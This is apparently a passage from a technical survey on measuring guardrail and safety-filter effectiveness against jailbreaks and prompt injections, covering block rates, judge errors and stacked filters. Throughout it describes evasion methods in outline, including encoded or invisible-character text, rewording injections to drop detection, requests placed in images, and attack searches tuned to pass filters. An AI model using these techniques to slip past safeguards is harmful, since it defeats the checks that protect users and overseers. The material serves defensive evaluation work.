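To test for this cause, the tester logs the exact input the filter received for each missed attack and checks whether it contains the attack. Scoring the injected instruction alone is not a reliable substitute, because ProtectAI's score rose sharply when the surrounding document was removed, even though the whole document had fit within the limit.

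#### Text that arrives but that the filter can't read

A filter may also receive every character of an encoded attack without recovering its meaning. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this failure from one in which a filter recovers the harmful content but still returns "safe".

They encoded 100 harmful requests and 100 matched benign ones in 19 ways and gave them to two filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They also trained a simple classifier on the filters' activations for the plain requests, then used it on the activations for the encoded ones. If this classifier could still tell harmful from benign, the filter's activations still represented the harmful content.

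Neither filter blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful requests in any genuine cipher. The classifier gave no usable reading for these ciphers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the filters had decoded anything. The clearest result came from text interleaved with invisible characters. For 8 requests in Llama Guard and 7 in WildGuard, the classifier found the harmful content, yet the filter returned "safe".

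Zhang and colleagues reached these small numbers by discarding much larger ones. Without a control for prompt length, their classifier seemed to work on 17 of the 19 encodings for one filter and 12 for the other. When it was trained on plain versions of the requests it was tested on, the 8 and 7 rose to 17 and 23. The researchers also caution that finding content in a filter's activations doesn't prove that the filter could have used it to reach its verdict.

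The distinction is still useful because the two failures have different remedies. Training on more examples of correct verdicts can help a filter that recovers the content and passes it anyway, but not one that never recovers it. A tester without access to activations can get some evidence by giving the filter the decoded text. If the filter blocks that version, the encoding was the obstacle, and decoding the text before filtering, as Yang and colleagues do with DecipherGuard, should raise the block rate.

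This remedy may have a limit. Zhang and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Fairoze and colleagues that no filter running much faster than the model it protects can separate adversarial from benign prompts in every case. The model will be able to read some prompts that a much faster filter can't, whatever the filter's cut-off.

Zhang and colleagues also found a plateau caused by a bug. One of the filters writes two line breaks before its verdict, so when they read the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" at the first position, they got a block rate of zero for a filter that blocks almost everything. Running a few blunt, unencoded attacks through the same code will expose such errors.

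### Harmless items in the attack set

A good filter should pass harmless text even if the attack set labels it an attack. If a share h of the set is harmless, the block rate can't exceed 1 − h at any setting that passes all the harmless text. Suppose 60 of the 150 low-scoring attacks in the invented sweep are harmless. The filter has then blocked 850 of 940 real attacks, or 90%, so the measured 85% understates its block rate on real attacks.

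Biswas had this problem with BIPIA, the public collection that supplied the injected instructions. Many of its categories are ordinary tasks, such as recommending a book or summarising a report. With all the categories included, the detectors again seemed to miss attacks with a confidence of about 0.99, but attacks scored no higher on average than clean documents. Biswas judged that a low score is arguably correct for a request for a book recommendation, and removed these categories. The detectors still confidently missed attacks in the remaining categories, which are the only ones included in the table above.

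The line between harmless tasks and attacks is debatable. Biswas gives translating a response as an example of a harmless task, but counts an injected change of language as an attack. ProtectAI and the larger Prompt Guard missed attacks in this category most often (27 and 25 of 30). A request to translate is harmless when it comes from the user, but in a stranger's e-mail it overrides what the user asked for, though the damage may be slight. Leaving this category out would raise the block rate reported for the same detectors.

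To check whether missed items are really attacks, someone who can't see the scores should relabel a sample of missed and blocked items using a written definition of an attack. The sample should include both because removing harmless items only from the misses would automatically raise the block rate. Shire and Kim had a second person relabel 200 of their harmless prompts in this way, and the two annotators agreed on whether the prompt was benign for 199 of them. They took their attack labels from the source collections without a similar check, so some of the 180 or so attacks that ProtectAI scored below 0.002 may be harmless.

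### Filters with few distinct scores

Some filters can be made stricter only in a few steps because their scores take only a few values. Bedrock's four confidence classes, for example, allow only three cut-offs. If no attack that gets past the Low strength setting is in the medium-confidence class, moving from Low to Medium won't change the block rate.

Other filters can give a continuous score, but nearly all their scores fall at the two ends of the range. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, studied a guard model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The verdict is practically settled by the end of the reasoning, and 99.8% of the scores were at zero or one. When Na required a benign block rate of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. Averaging the verdicts from several runs would produce few intermediate scores, because only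 2.5% of the guard's verdicts on text changed when Na had it reason afresh five times. Na's own guard, which gives a probability without reasoning, has scores spread over the whole range.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found a similar contrast among three filters. Changing the cut-off strongly affected the results of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3, which were both trained as filters and performed best near 0.1, well below the usual 0.5. It had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model without such training, which tended to block too much at every setting.

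This cause is the easiest to identify, because the tester can list the distinct scores in the log and count the attacks at each. Rounding can make quite different scores look the same, for example by showing both as 0.00, so it helps to ask for more decimal places first.

Plotting software can hide the steps in the block rate by drawing a straight line between neighbouring scores, which suggests settings that the filter doesn't have. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* examined public code that did this whenever no score matched the requested cut-off. For one very simple classifier, the code reported a benign block rate of 50% at a cut-off of 0.5, but counting the blocked inputs directly gave 23 of 1,500, or 1.5%. Direct counting changed the benign block rate in 19 of 21 configurations.

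### Output filters with nothing to block

When the model refuses, an output filter has only a harmless response to read. If the filter passes every refusal, then in the notation used earlier q is zero, and the block rate reduces to

b = a₀r ≤ a₀

Even a perfect output filter can't have a block rate above the undefended ASR. If the model refuses 97 attacks in 100 and complies with the rest, the block rate levels off at 3%.

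*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* gives an example from Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Before 10 March 2025, Unit 42 tested the filters of three cloud platforms on 123 jailbreak prompts, chosen because people had judged them successful in earlier tests. All the filters were at their strictest settings, and the platforms ran the same underlying model.

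The three platforms blocked 65, 112 and 114 of the prompts with only their input filters on, and 2, 1 and 0 with only their output filters on. Unit 42 explains that the model had often refused by itself. Although the prompts had worked before, not all of them worked against this model.

Unit 42 also saw harmful responses get past output filters, so refusals don't fully explain the low block counts. How much they explain can't be worked out from the counts alone. The output filter on the first platform blocked 2 responses to the 123 prompts, which would be all the harmful ones if the model complied with only 2 prompts, but would leave 38 missed if it complied with 40. To find out, the tester has to judge all the responses and calculate the share of harmful ones that the filter blocked, which is r for an output filter.

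### When a plateau matters

In the invented sweep, 15% of the attacks pass the filter at a cut-off of 0.05. If a fraction w of these succeed against the model, the attack success rate (ASR) is 15% × w. If w is zero, the plateau is harmless, and there is no reason to accept more false alarms for a higher block rate. The plateau is more serious when w is larger. The tester can find w by running the passed attacks against the model and judging the responses.

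Biswas did this with the 210 document injections, asking two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, to summarise the documents. Without a filter, 41% of the injections worked on the 7B model and 43% on the 3B model. The injections that the two larger detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught.

| Detector | ASR with the detector (7B, 3B) | Working attacks blocked, r (7B, 3B) |
|---|---|---|
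| None | 41%, 43% | – |
| ProtectAI | 26%, 29% | 36%, 32% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 25%, 23% | 40%, 47% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 40%, 42% | 3%, 2% |

This plateau is serious because resetting the cut-offs did not end it, and roughly four in ten of the attacks that passed did what the attacker wanted. The smallest detector lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by about one percentage point.

The average also doesn't show the large differences between types of attack. Injections that told the model to replace words with emoji worked every time, and the larger Prompt Guard missed 16 of 30. It missed 22 of 30 injections that asked for a simple cipher, but these seldom worked. In a smaller sample on the 3B model, only 1 in 13 did. Stopping the missed emoji attacks would lower ASR much more than stopping the missed cipher attacks, although it would raise the block rate less.

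In another experiment, the block rate fell sharply and ASR probably fell too. Biswas had a language model reword 91 injections as ordinary prose and kept the version of each that the detector scored lowest. The share blocked by the larger Prompt Guard dropped from 41% to 1%, but the rewording also weakened the instructions. Before it, 38.5% of the injections worked on the 3B model. Afterwards 15.4% did, all of them undetected. If the original injections that the detector missed had worked as often as those it blocked, ASR with the detector in place would have fallen from about 23% to 15%. Some attacks can still evade a detector and work after rewording. Against ProtectAI, 9 of the 13 reworded emoji injections did both.

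A tester who measures w has to check for responses that the judge did not grade. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study of seven safeguards, the automatic judge did not grade 240 of 8,003 responses. Of these, 197 came from the main type of attack, and 152 of those turned out to be successes. Counting ungraded responses as failed attacks would have made the safeguards look better than they were. For one filter, which blocks text that is improbable under a language model, ASR could be anywhere from 65% to 75% depending on how the ungraded responses were counted.

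Since w depends on the model, a developer who replaces the model should rerun the attacks that passed the filter, even if the filter stays the same.

### Why rescaling the scores doesn't help

The missed attacks have misleadingly low scores, but the usual methods of recalibrating scores don't make any new pair of b and f available. Recalibration converts the scores so that, for example, about 30% of the inputs that score 0.3 really are attacks. The usual methods apply one increasing function g to every score, so if attack A scored higher than legitimate input B before the conversion, it still does afterwards. Blocking everything with s ≥ τ is therefore the same as blocking everything with g(s) ≥ g(τ). *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) proves that the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that many classifiers use to turn a raw score into a probability, preserves the order of scores.

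Recalibration can make a plateau look smaller, though. One common method divides the log-odds of every score by a constant. With a constant of 10, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.57 and a score of 0.05 becomes 0.43. In the invented sweep, the range with only 30 attacks would shrink from nine tenths of the scale to about a seventh. The curve would look much steeper, but there would still be 820 attacks above that range and 150 below it. Plotting b against f is safer than plotting b against the cut-off, because the curve of b against f stays the same under any such conversion.

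Good calibration doesn't rule out confident misses either. The standard measure, expected calibration error, groups all inputs by score and averages the gap between each group's scores and its actual share of attacks. Biswas shows that m confidently missed attacks among N inputs add at most m/N to this error. The 150 low-scoring attacks from the invented sweep would add at most 0.0015 in a set of 100,000 inputs. For the larger Prompt Guard on documents with harmful injected content, the error was a fairly low 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 over the attacks alone.

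Setting a separate cut-off for each source, such as e-mails and chat messages, does change how inputs from different sources rank against each other. This helps when the scores for one source are only shifted or compressed, as with the Qwen detector. *Reflex-Guard* recommends adapting cut-offs to the type of attack, which is harder because the filter would have to recognise the type before deciding whether the text is an attack.

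### What can raise the block rate

If the filter scores the missed attacks no higher than legitimate text, it needs different information to tell the two apart, which can come from new training data. Biswas argues that detectors should learn to recognise an instruction inside someone else's text, whether or not the instruction's wording is harmful.

New training data may, however, help only with prompts similar to those added. Shire and Kim tried to reduce false alarms by adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training set. False alarms almost disappeared on test prompts written to similar guidelines, but largely remained on prompts from public collections, even when they added more examples. The same could happen with missed attacks, so a developer who trains on them should measure the new block rate on attacks from a different source.

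Adding a second filter can also raise the block rate, but only by the share of attacks in the test set that it alone catches, and it adds its own false alarms. The gain is small when both filters miss the same kinds of attack, and every detector that Biswas tested did badly on injected changes of task.

Filters of different kinds may complement each other better. In one test, Biswas added text to each attack telling the Qwen detector to consider the content safe. Qwen's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. The same text made the other detectors more likely to flag the attacks, and the miss rate of the larger Prompt Guard fell from 56% to 4%. An attacker would find it harder to get past both, at least with this trick.

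Sending uncertain cases to a person or a slower model works only if the filter gives the missed attacks uncertain scores. Na's guard, whose scores were evenly spread, made errors in 17.2% of all cases and in 5.5% after the least certain half was excluded. In the invented sweep, reviewing everything scored between 0.05 and 0.95 would catch at most 30 attacks and miss the 150 scored below 0.05.

When the filter never received the attack, the fix is to cover more of the input by marking the right part of the prompt, processing long documents in segments, decoding text, or adding a filter that can process images. The existing filter may already detect the attack once it receives the text, which is worth testing before training a new one.

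## Which part of the system stopped the attacks?

A low attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show that the filter works, because the model may have refused the attacks by itself. To find out which one stopped the attacks, a tester has to count the filter's blocks and the model's refusals separately, then run the same attacks with no filter.

### Counting blocks and refusals separately

Since the model never answers a prompt that the input filter has blocked, no attack can be both blocked and refused by the model. A tester can therefore count the two from responses already on file. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, do this for several filters. (They are not the group that tested filters on encoded requests.) They count a response as a block only if it matches the filter's fixed message exactly, because a search for similar wording would also pick up some of the model's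 own refusals. A judge then reads the remaining responses and decides which are refusals. The filter's share of the refusals is

share = blocks / (blocks + model refusals)

A second judge decides which responses are harmful, and a response can be judged both a refusal and harmful. In 259 of 5,000 responses, the model refused and then partly answered anyway. Other responses are neither, for example because they miss the point of the request. A tester should therefore count every outcome directly. In one test of 100 attacks, the filter blocked 28. The model refused 21, refused another 13 but still gave harmful content, complied with 35, and neither refused nor gave harmful content in the other 3. The ASR was 48% (13 + 35), and the filter accounted for 28 of the 62 refusals, or 45%.

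With an output filter, the tester also has to save the model's response before the filter replaces it with a fixed message, because that response may have been a refusal. Someone testing a system from outside may not know what the fixed message is. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Hackett and Garraghan, who distinguished blocks from refusals quite reliably using status codes, response times and writing style.

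The share shows which component produced the refusals, but not how many attacks would have worked without the filter. To find that number, the tester needs the undefended ASR. In one comparison, Llama Guard 3 screened the same 100 plainly worded harmful requests for two open models that accept both text and images. It blocked 81 both times because it read the same text.

| Model behind Llama Guard 3 | Filter's share of refusals | ASR without filter | ASR with filter |
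|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 84% | 5% | 5% |
| Pixtral-12B | 89% | 45% | 9% |

The filter produced most of the refusals in both systems. With Pixtral, it also stopped four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but with InternVL3 it made no measurable difference to how many attacks succeeded.

### The same filter with a share of 0%, 45% or 99%

Zhang and colleagues then changed the filter's input but kept the same two models and the same filter, WildGuard, which accepts only text.

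| What WildGuard received | Blocks per 100 attacks | Model refusals | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | 36 or 91 | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

In the first setting, each harmful request was written legibly in an image, and the accompanying text was an instruction to answer the question in the image. WildGuard received only that text. It blocked none of the 100 requests, although it had blocked all of them when they were sent as text. It also blocked none of 200 harmless requests sent as images, so a tester who measured only false alarms would have given it a perfect score.

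In the other two settings, the attacker disguised the request as a programming exercise or a problem in formal logic. In the second setting, WildGuard received the disguised text and blocked fewer attacks than the model refused. The attack success rate (ASR) there was 25% to 48%, compared with 39% to 60% without a filter. In the third setting, ASR was 1%. A second round of data collection gave nearly the same counts.

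#### Why the 99% cannot occur in use

In the third setting, the attacker still sent the disguised request to the model, but the test software gave WildGuard the original request from the benchmark. A filter in a real product is never given the original. The filter would have to recover that text from the disguised request, which the disguise is meant to prevent.

The mistake makes a filter look much better than it is. WildGuard lowered ASR by 38 to 59 percentage points with the original text, but by only 9 to 20 points with the disguised text. The smallest of the four reductions with the disguised text could have been due to chance.

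This mistake is also easy to make. The reference software that Zhang and colleagues examined has a single field for the prompt, so it can't store what the attacker sent separately from what the benchmark recorded. A widely used collection of image jailbreaks stores both versions side by side without marking which is which. Zhang and colleagues checked that collection and four other published test programs and found no published results inflated by this mistake. Their only confirmed case is in their own measurements, so the problem may be rare.

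Defences that rewrite the answer can benefit from the same mistake. ECSO has the model check whether its first answer was harmful. If so, the model answers again from a written description of the image instead of the image itself. When ECSO received the original request, it lowered ASR by 8 to 38 points on the two models. When it received the disguised request, the changes in ASR ranged from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 4, and none was statistically significant.

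Zhang and colleagues had predicted that the original text would help mainly by making the harm check more accurate. They tested this by supplying the text to one step at a time. Supplying it to the harm check changed ASR by at most 4 points, while supplying it to the step that writes the new answer lowered ASR by 18 and 26 points in the two tests where the overall effect was large. The most likely reason is that the model was now refusing a plainly worded request that the attacker had never sent. The test had mostly replaced the attack with an easier one, which made ECSO seem to detect the attack.

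### The same gap behind two different models

Zhang and colleagues compared WildGuard, a filter that reads only text, with GuardReasoner-VL, which also reads images. When a request was sent as an image, WildGuard had nothing to classify.

| Model and filter | Filter's blocks | Model's refusals | ASR without filter | ASR with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, WildGuard | 0 | 91 | 8% | 7% |
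| InternVL3, GuardReasoner-VL | 99 | 1 | 8% | 0% |
| Pixtral, WildGuard | 0 | 36 | 60% | 59% |
| Pixtral, GuardReasoner-VL | 98 | 0 | 60% | 2% |

InternVL3 refuses most of these requests without a filter, and WildGuard didn't block any of the attacks. A developer who saw only the 7% ASR might wrongly conclude that WildGuard was protecting the system. Pixtral refused only 36 of the 100 requests behind the same filter, and ASR was 59%. Replacing InternVL3 with Pixtral would therefore raise ASR by 52 points, even though the filter had worked no better with InternVL3.

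WildGuard blocked none of the images, so it left the system unchanged, and the one-point differences between the runs with and without it are noise. Llama Guard 3, which also blocked none of them, gave 9% and 61%. Any other effect of a point or two in these tests could also be noise.

### What an attack success rate measured on the model alone leaves out

Much jailbreak research tests the model without any filter. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026; first version December 2025) argues that such results can overstate the danger to deployed systems. The study counts an attack as successful only if it gets past an input filter, the model's answer gets past an output filter, and a judge finds that answer harmful.

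The study used 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. It tested ten types of jailbreak, seven models and six filters, though not in every combination. For each combination tested, it reports the attack success rate on the model alone and the pass rate, which is the share of attacks that the filter flags neither in the input nor in the output.

On the open model Mistral-7B, an automated attack called TAP succeeded on 98% of the requests. Only 28% passed OpenAI's moderation filter and 8% passed Llama Guard, so the attack success rate with Llama Guard could be at most 8%. Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every type of jailbreak they tried can be detected by at least one filter, so earlier studies may have overestimated how well these attacks work in practice.

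The pass rate (100% minus the block rate) is only an upper limit on ASR. For example, the AutoDAN attack worked on 17% of the requests against Llama-2-7B, while 57% passed OpenAI's filter. The study's tables mark a pass rate in red if it is above the model's ASR and in green if it is below, and the text presents the mostly green results as a sign that filters are effective. But a red cell doesn't show that a filter failed, because the 43% that this filter blocked could have included all the attacks that worked.

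Xin and colleagues also show how often input filters blocked working and failing attacks on Mistral-7B. With ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites the request and hides it in another task, Llama Guard blocked about 88% of the working attacks and 69% of the failing ones. OpenAI's filter blocked 38% and 13%. Both filters caught working attacks more often than failing ones, the reverse of what Luo and colleagues found with their probe. Without a filter, about 85% of the ReNeLLM attacks worked. Llama Guard at the input would lower that to about 10%, and OpenAI's filter to 53%.

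Two of the six filters, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and a 2024 version of Meta's Prompt Guard, stopped almost every attack. However, o3 also flagged 14% of the harmless requests, and Prompt Guard flagged all of them. Prompt Guard's near-zero pass rates are therefore no evidence that it can recognise an attack.

#### Input or output?

Separate input and output block rates help show which stage stopped the attacks, but the output rate must be read with the attack success rate. Xin and colleagues tested Crescendo, an attack that builds up to the harmful request over several turns, on GPT-4 Turbo. Llama Guard flagged 96% of the inputs and 14% of the outputs.

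The output rate of 14% should be compared with 32%, because only 32% of these attacks worked and a perfect output filter would have flagged only those. Llama Guard's output check therefore caught at most 14 of every 32 successful attacks, which is less than half. The input check clearly accounted for most of the detections here, although Xin and colleagues emphasise that the final harmful output remains detectable.

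#### When the attacker knows about the filter

The attackers in the main tests did not try to get past a filter. Xin and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which TAP attacked Mistral-7B behind OpenAI's filter. The filter reduced the attack success rate from 97.6% to 28.4%. The researchers then changed the search to continue until the harmful answer also passed the filter. The success rate rose to 88.3%, and the average number of search rounds increased from 2.0 to 3.4.

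So an ASR measured on the model alone greatly overstated the success of an attacker who ignored the filter, but was only about nine points too high for one who took it into account. It remains the right measure of the model's own resistance, but its accuracy as an estimate for a deployed system depends on the attacker.

### How much does a second filter add?

Many products use several filters. Suppose two filters read the same attacks, and neither changes the prompt. Let p₁ be the ASR with only the first filter and p₂ the ASR with only the second. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the ASR with both as

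p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between success against the first filter and success against the second. It is positive if the same attacks tend to succeed against both. If ρ is zero, the success rate against both filters together is the product of the two separate rates.

In the invented set of 100 attacks, 40 work without a filter. If the first filter blocks 30 of those 40 and the second blocks 20, p₁ is 10% and p₂ is 20%. Their product is 0.02, and the square root in the formula is 0.12, so the ASR with both filters is 0.02 + 0.12ρ.

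| Of the 10 attacks that beat the first filter, how many also beat the second? | ρ | ASR with both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.17 | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 10% |

In the third row, the second filter misses half of all working attacks and half of those that get past the first filter, so the two filters' mistakes on working attacks are independent. Yet ρ is 0.25, because the other 60 attacks fail against both systems whatever the filters do, and this alone correlates the outcomes. ASR is 5%, while multiplying the two systems' ASRs gives only 2% because it counts the model's own resistance twice.

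The ASR would fall to 2% only if the second filter were unusually good at catching attacks the first one misses. If the filters err independently, the expected ASR is the undefended ASR multiplied by each filter's miss rate on working attacks: 40% × 25% × 50% = 5%. Real filters often miss the same kinds of attack, in which case the actual ASR is higher than this estimate. In the last row, the second filter stops none of the working attacks that the first one misses.

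### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether real safeguards complement one another, using the seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B described earlier. They chose Vicuna because a study of shared failures needs a model that attacks often succeed against. They repeated much of the work on Llama-2-7B. Both models date from 2023 and are far behind current ones, so the success rates can't be applied to today's systems.

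Five of the seven safeguards can block a prompt. One measures how improbable the text is under a language model, and another looks for odd tokens. The third is a guard model, and the last two are probes of the protected model's activations. The block rates of all five on Vicuna depended heavily on the type of attack.

| Safeguard | Fluent attacks | Attacks with a fixed string added | Plain harmful requests |
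|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable text | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Odd tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guard model | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Probe, middle layer | 0% | 22% | 89% |
| Probe, early layer | 0% | 0% | 21% |

The first safeguard works perfectly or not at all, depending on the column. Switching to Llama-2 did not change the block rates of the three safeguards that read only the text, but the middle-layer probe blocked 49% of the fluent attacks instead of none. Even a probe's block rate therefore has to be measured again whenever the model changes.

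The other two safeguards never block a prompt. One adds an instruction that encourages the model to refuse, and the other sends the model several slightly altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the answers.

The guard model, as noted earlier, cut ASR by 71 points against the fluent attacks, from 74% to 3%. It cut ASR by only about 3 points, from 22% with no safeguard to 19%, against a second type of attack, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request on a much smaller search budget. Most of the second type of attacks that failed would therefore have failed without the guard model.

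A high block rate can mislead in the same way. Alotaibi and Ahmed pooled 800 attack prompts from all their searches on Llama-2 and tested every safeguard on them. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of them, or 64%, but hardly changed which attacks succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The odd-token detector blocked only 295 but had a considerably larger effect on which attacks succeeded.

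This is also why they recommend including the unprotected model in any comparison of safeguards. On Vicuna, the improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of the 800 prompts, so the model alone determined which attacks succeeded. The two safeguards therefore had identical results on every prompt, a correlation of 1, which might otherwise suggest that they share a weakness.

#### Predicting the combination from its parts

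Combining safeguards can help less than separate tests predict. Counting the requests on which every safeguard failed in separate tests predicts an ASR of 47% for the six safeguards other than the guard model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six together, the ASR was 57%, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone, so combining them helped less than half as much as predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

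They attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but part of it probably has a simpler cause. The search for attacks involves chance, so two runs against the unprotected model don't succeed on exactly the same requests. The correlation between such runs was 0.62. With this correlation and the 74% success rate, the two-filter formula gives 67%, so two safeguards that did nothing would appear to lower ASR by 7 points. The predictions for the four pairs were between 59% and 67%. Testing both safeguards on the same prompts avoids this error, but it can't show what an attacker would achieve against the combination.

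Every test used the same 100 harmless prompts, so chance in the search can't explain the differences in how many were refused. Vicuna alone refused 8. At least one of the seven safeguards led to a refusal on 60, so the predicted rate of false refusals was 60%. The assembled system refused 83, including all of those 60 and another 23 that no safeguard had stopped on its own.

The prediction would have been right for filters that only block or pass a text. Here the added instruction and the altered copies change the model's behavior, so the safeguards can together cause refusals that none causes alone. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, chosen because models often refuse them wrongly, the predicted refusal rate was 90%, but the assembled system refused 398 (99.5%). Most of the safeguards responsible for these refusals had no measurable effect on the fluent attacks.

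## How far can a measured attack success rate be trusted?

Two testers can put the same filter in front of the same model and report very different attack success rates (ASRs). They may disagree on whether a vague answer counts as a success, or one may allow the attacker a hundred attempts and the other only one. Only some of these choices also change the block rate.

### Where the judge sets the bar

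Answers to harmful requests range from flat refusal to full help, so the tester has to decide how much help counts as a successful attack. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) graded responses on a five-point scale and counted level 3 and above as harmful. At level 1 the model refuses and explains why. At level 2 it seems to engage but avoids giving the content. At level 3 it gives some relevant information with large gaps or caveats. At level 4 it mostly complies but adds doubts or disclaimers, and at level 5 it complies fully.

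In the invented attack set, the filter blocked 60 of 100 attacks and the model answered the other 40. Suppose 24 of those answers are at level 1, 6 at level 2, 4 at level 3, 3 at level 4 and 3 at level 5.

| Lowest level that counts as a success | ASR | Block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 60% |
| 3 | 10% | 60% |
| 4 | 6% | 60% |
| 5 | 3% | 60% |

Raising the success threshold from level 3 to level 5 cuts ASR by more than two thirds. The block rate stays at 60% because the filter made its decisions before anyone graded the answers. The undefended ASR also falls, so the tester has to recalculate r, the block rate on working attacks, which may rise or fall.

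### Errors by the judge

Judges make mistakes even with a fixed bar. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, gave four automated judges the same 596 responses, each already labelled by three people. One was a classifier trained for the task, from the HarmBench collection of jailbreak tests. The other three were small general-purpose models with a short grading instruction. The ASRs in the last column are calculated from Gao's figures.

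| Judge | Real successes it recognised | Its "successes" that people confirmed | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

A developer could report an attack success rate of 3% or 53% for the same responses, depending on the judge. The three general-purpose judges are weak by current standards, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger models may do much better. But many people use such judges without checking them.

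Gao suggests multiplying the reported ASR by the share of "successes" that people confirm, which is the judge's precision. This works for the classifier, whose 53% becomes 44%. It makes the Qwen2.5-7B figure slightly worse, because that judge's main fault is missing real successes. Dividing by the share it recognises (its recall) corrects for this too:

true ASR = measured ASR × precision / recall

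Precision depends on how many attacks succeed, so the tester has to estimate both quantities from a human-labelled sample of the same test.

A judge can also treat two systems differently. If it recognises a share h of real successes and wrongly counts a share e of failures as successes, then on average

measured ASR = h × a + e × (1 − a)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to compare two systems that both have a true ASR of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, a post by the testing software maker Promptfoo, gives values of h and e that produce these results. For the first system h is 76% and e is 16%, and for the second h is 90% and e is 30%.

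Counting failed attacks as successes distorts ASR most when few attacks succeed. According to Gao's figures, the HarmBench classifier counts about 16% of failed attacks as successes. With the same error rates, a system with a true ASR of 1% would have a measured ASR of about 17%. In practice the error would probably be smaller, since most responses from such a system are plain refusals that are easy to judge.

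A filter changes the calculation, because a judge should never mistake the fixed message for a success. The judge can therefore err only on attacks that pass the filter, so the measured ASR becomes h × a + e × (1 − b − a). In the invented set, with h at 90% and e at 10%, the measured ASR is 12% with the filter and 42% without it. The tester would calculate r as 71%, although the true value is 75%.

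#### When judges do no better than guessing

Schwinn and colleagues report much lower accuracy for automated judges than Gao does. They compared four automated judges with human labels on 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right half the time. On answers to plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another. In Gao's test, the same classifier was right 90% of the time.

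The difference probably comes from how the responses were chosen. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals that make up most of an ordinary test and left the hard cases. The finding casts doubt on verdicts about flagged responses, which are the ones ASR counts, but it doesn't mean that half of all verdicts in a jailbreak test are wrong. Adding judges doesn't reliably fix the problem, because the four judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

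#### When a rule is the judge

Simple rules also produce errors. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) studied systems that search a collection of documents and give the model the passages they find. The attacker plants passages that support a false answer. One defence, TrustRAG, removes suspicious passages and has the model resolve contradictions between the remaining passages and its own knowledge.

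The measured effect of a defence can depend on how successes are counted. In a test of the TrustRAG defence on 100 questions with one planted passage each, two methods scored the same responses. A rule that looked for the false answer in the response counted 60 successes both with and without TrustRAG. A language model that judged whether the response endorsed the false answer counted 35 successes without TrustRAG and 11 with it, a reduction of about two thirds.

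Dahal and Xiong read the 40 pairs of responses in which the rule's verdict had changed, 20 of them counted as stopped attacks and 20 as new successes. They confirmed 16 of the stopped attacks but only 6 of the new successes. In the other 14, the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting the planted evidence. On a second set of questions, the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two defences. Under the rule, 46 attacks succeeded against TrustRAG and 42 against its rival. With the language model as judge, the counts were 7 and 20.

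The language model was not a perfect judge either. It gave a definite verdict on 69 responses and agreed with people on 64 of them, but it was uncertain about another 26. Qin and colleagues' rule avoids the problem with mentions because printing the preset string was itself the attacker's goal.

### One attempt or many

An attacker whose first message fails can send another. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier tries. One try fails with probability 1 − p and all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

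1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, the chance is about 10% in 10 tries, 63% in 100 and 98% in 392.

Suppose instead that 1% of the attacks in a set work every time and the other 99% never work. The ASR is again 1% after one run through the set, and it is still 1% after a hundred runs. A one-attempt ASR of 1% is compatible with both cases, so it is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker would achieve.

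Real results fall between these extremes. If each attack has its own fixed chance of success and the tries are independent, the success rate after k tries is at least the average one-try rate and at most what the formula gives for that average. An attacker who learns from each refusal could succeed more often than the formula predicts.

Anthropic publishes attack success rates for several attempts. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), gives them for a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test with especially strong attacks. VentureBeat's account of the Opus 4.6 system card gives figures for that model operating a graphical interface without added safeguards.

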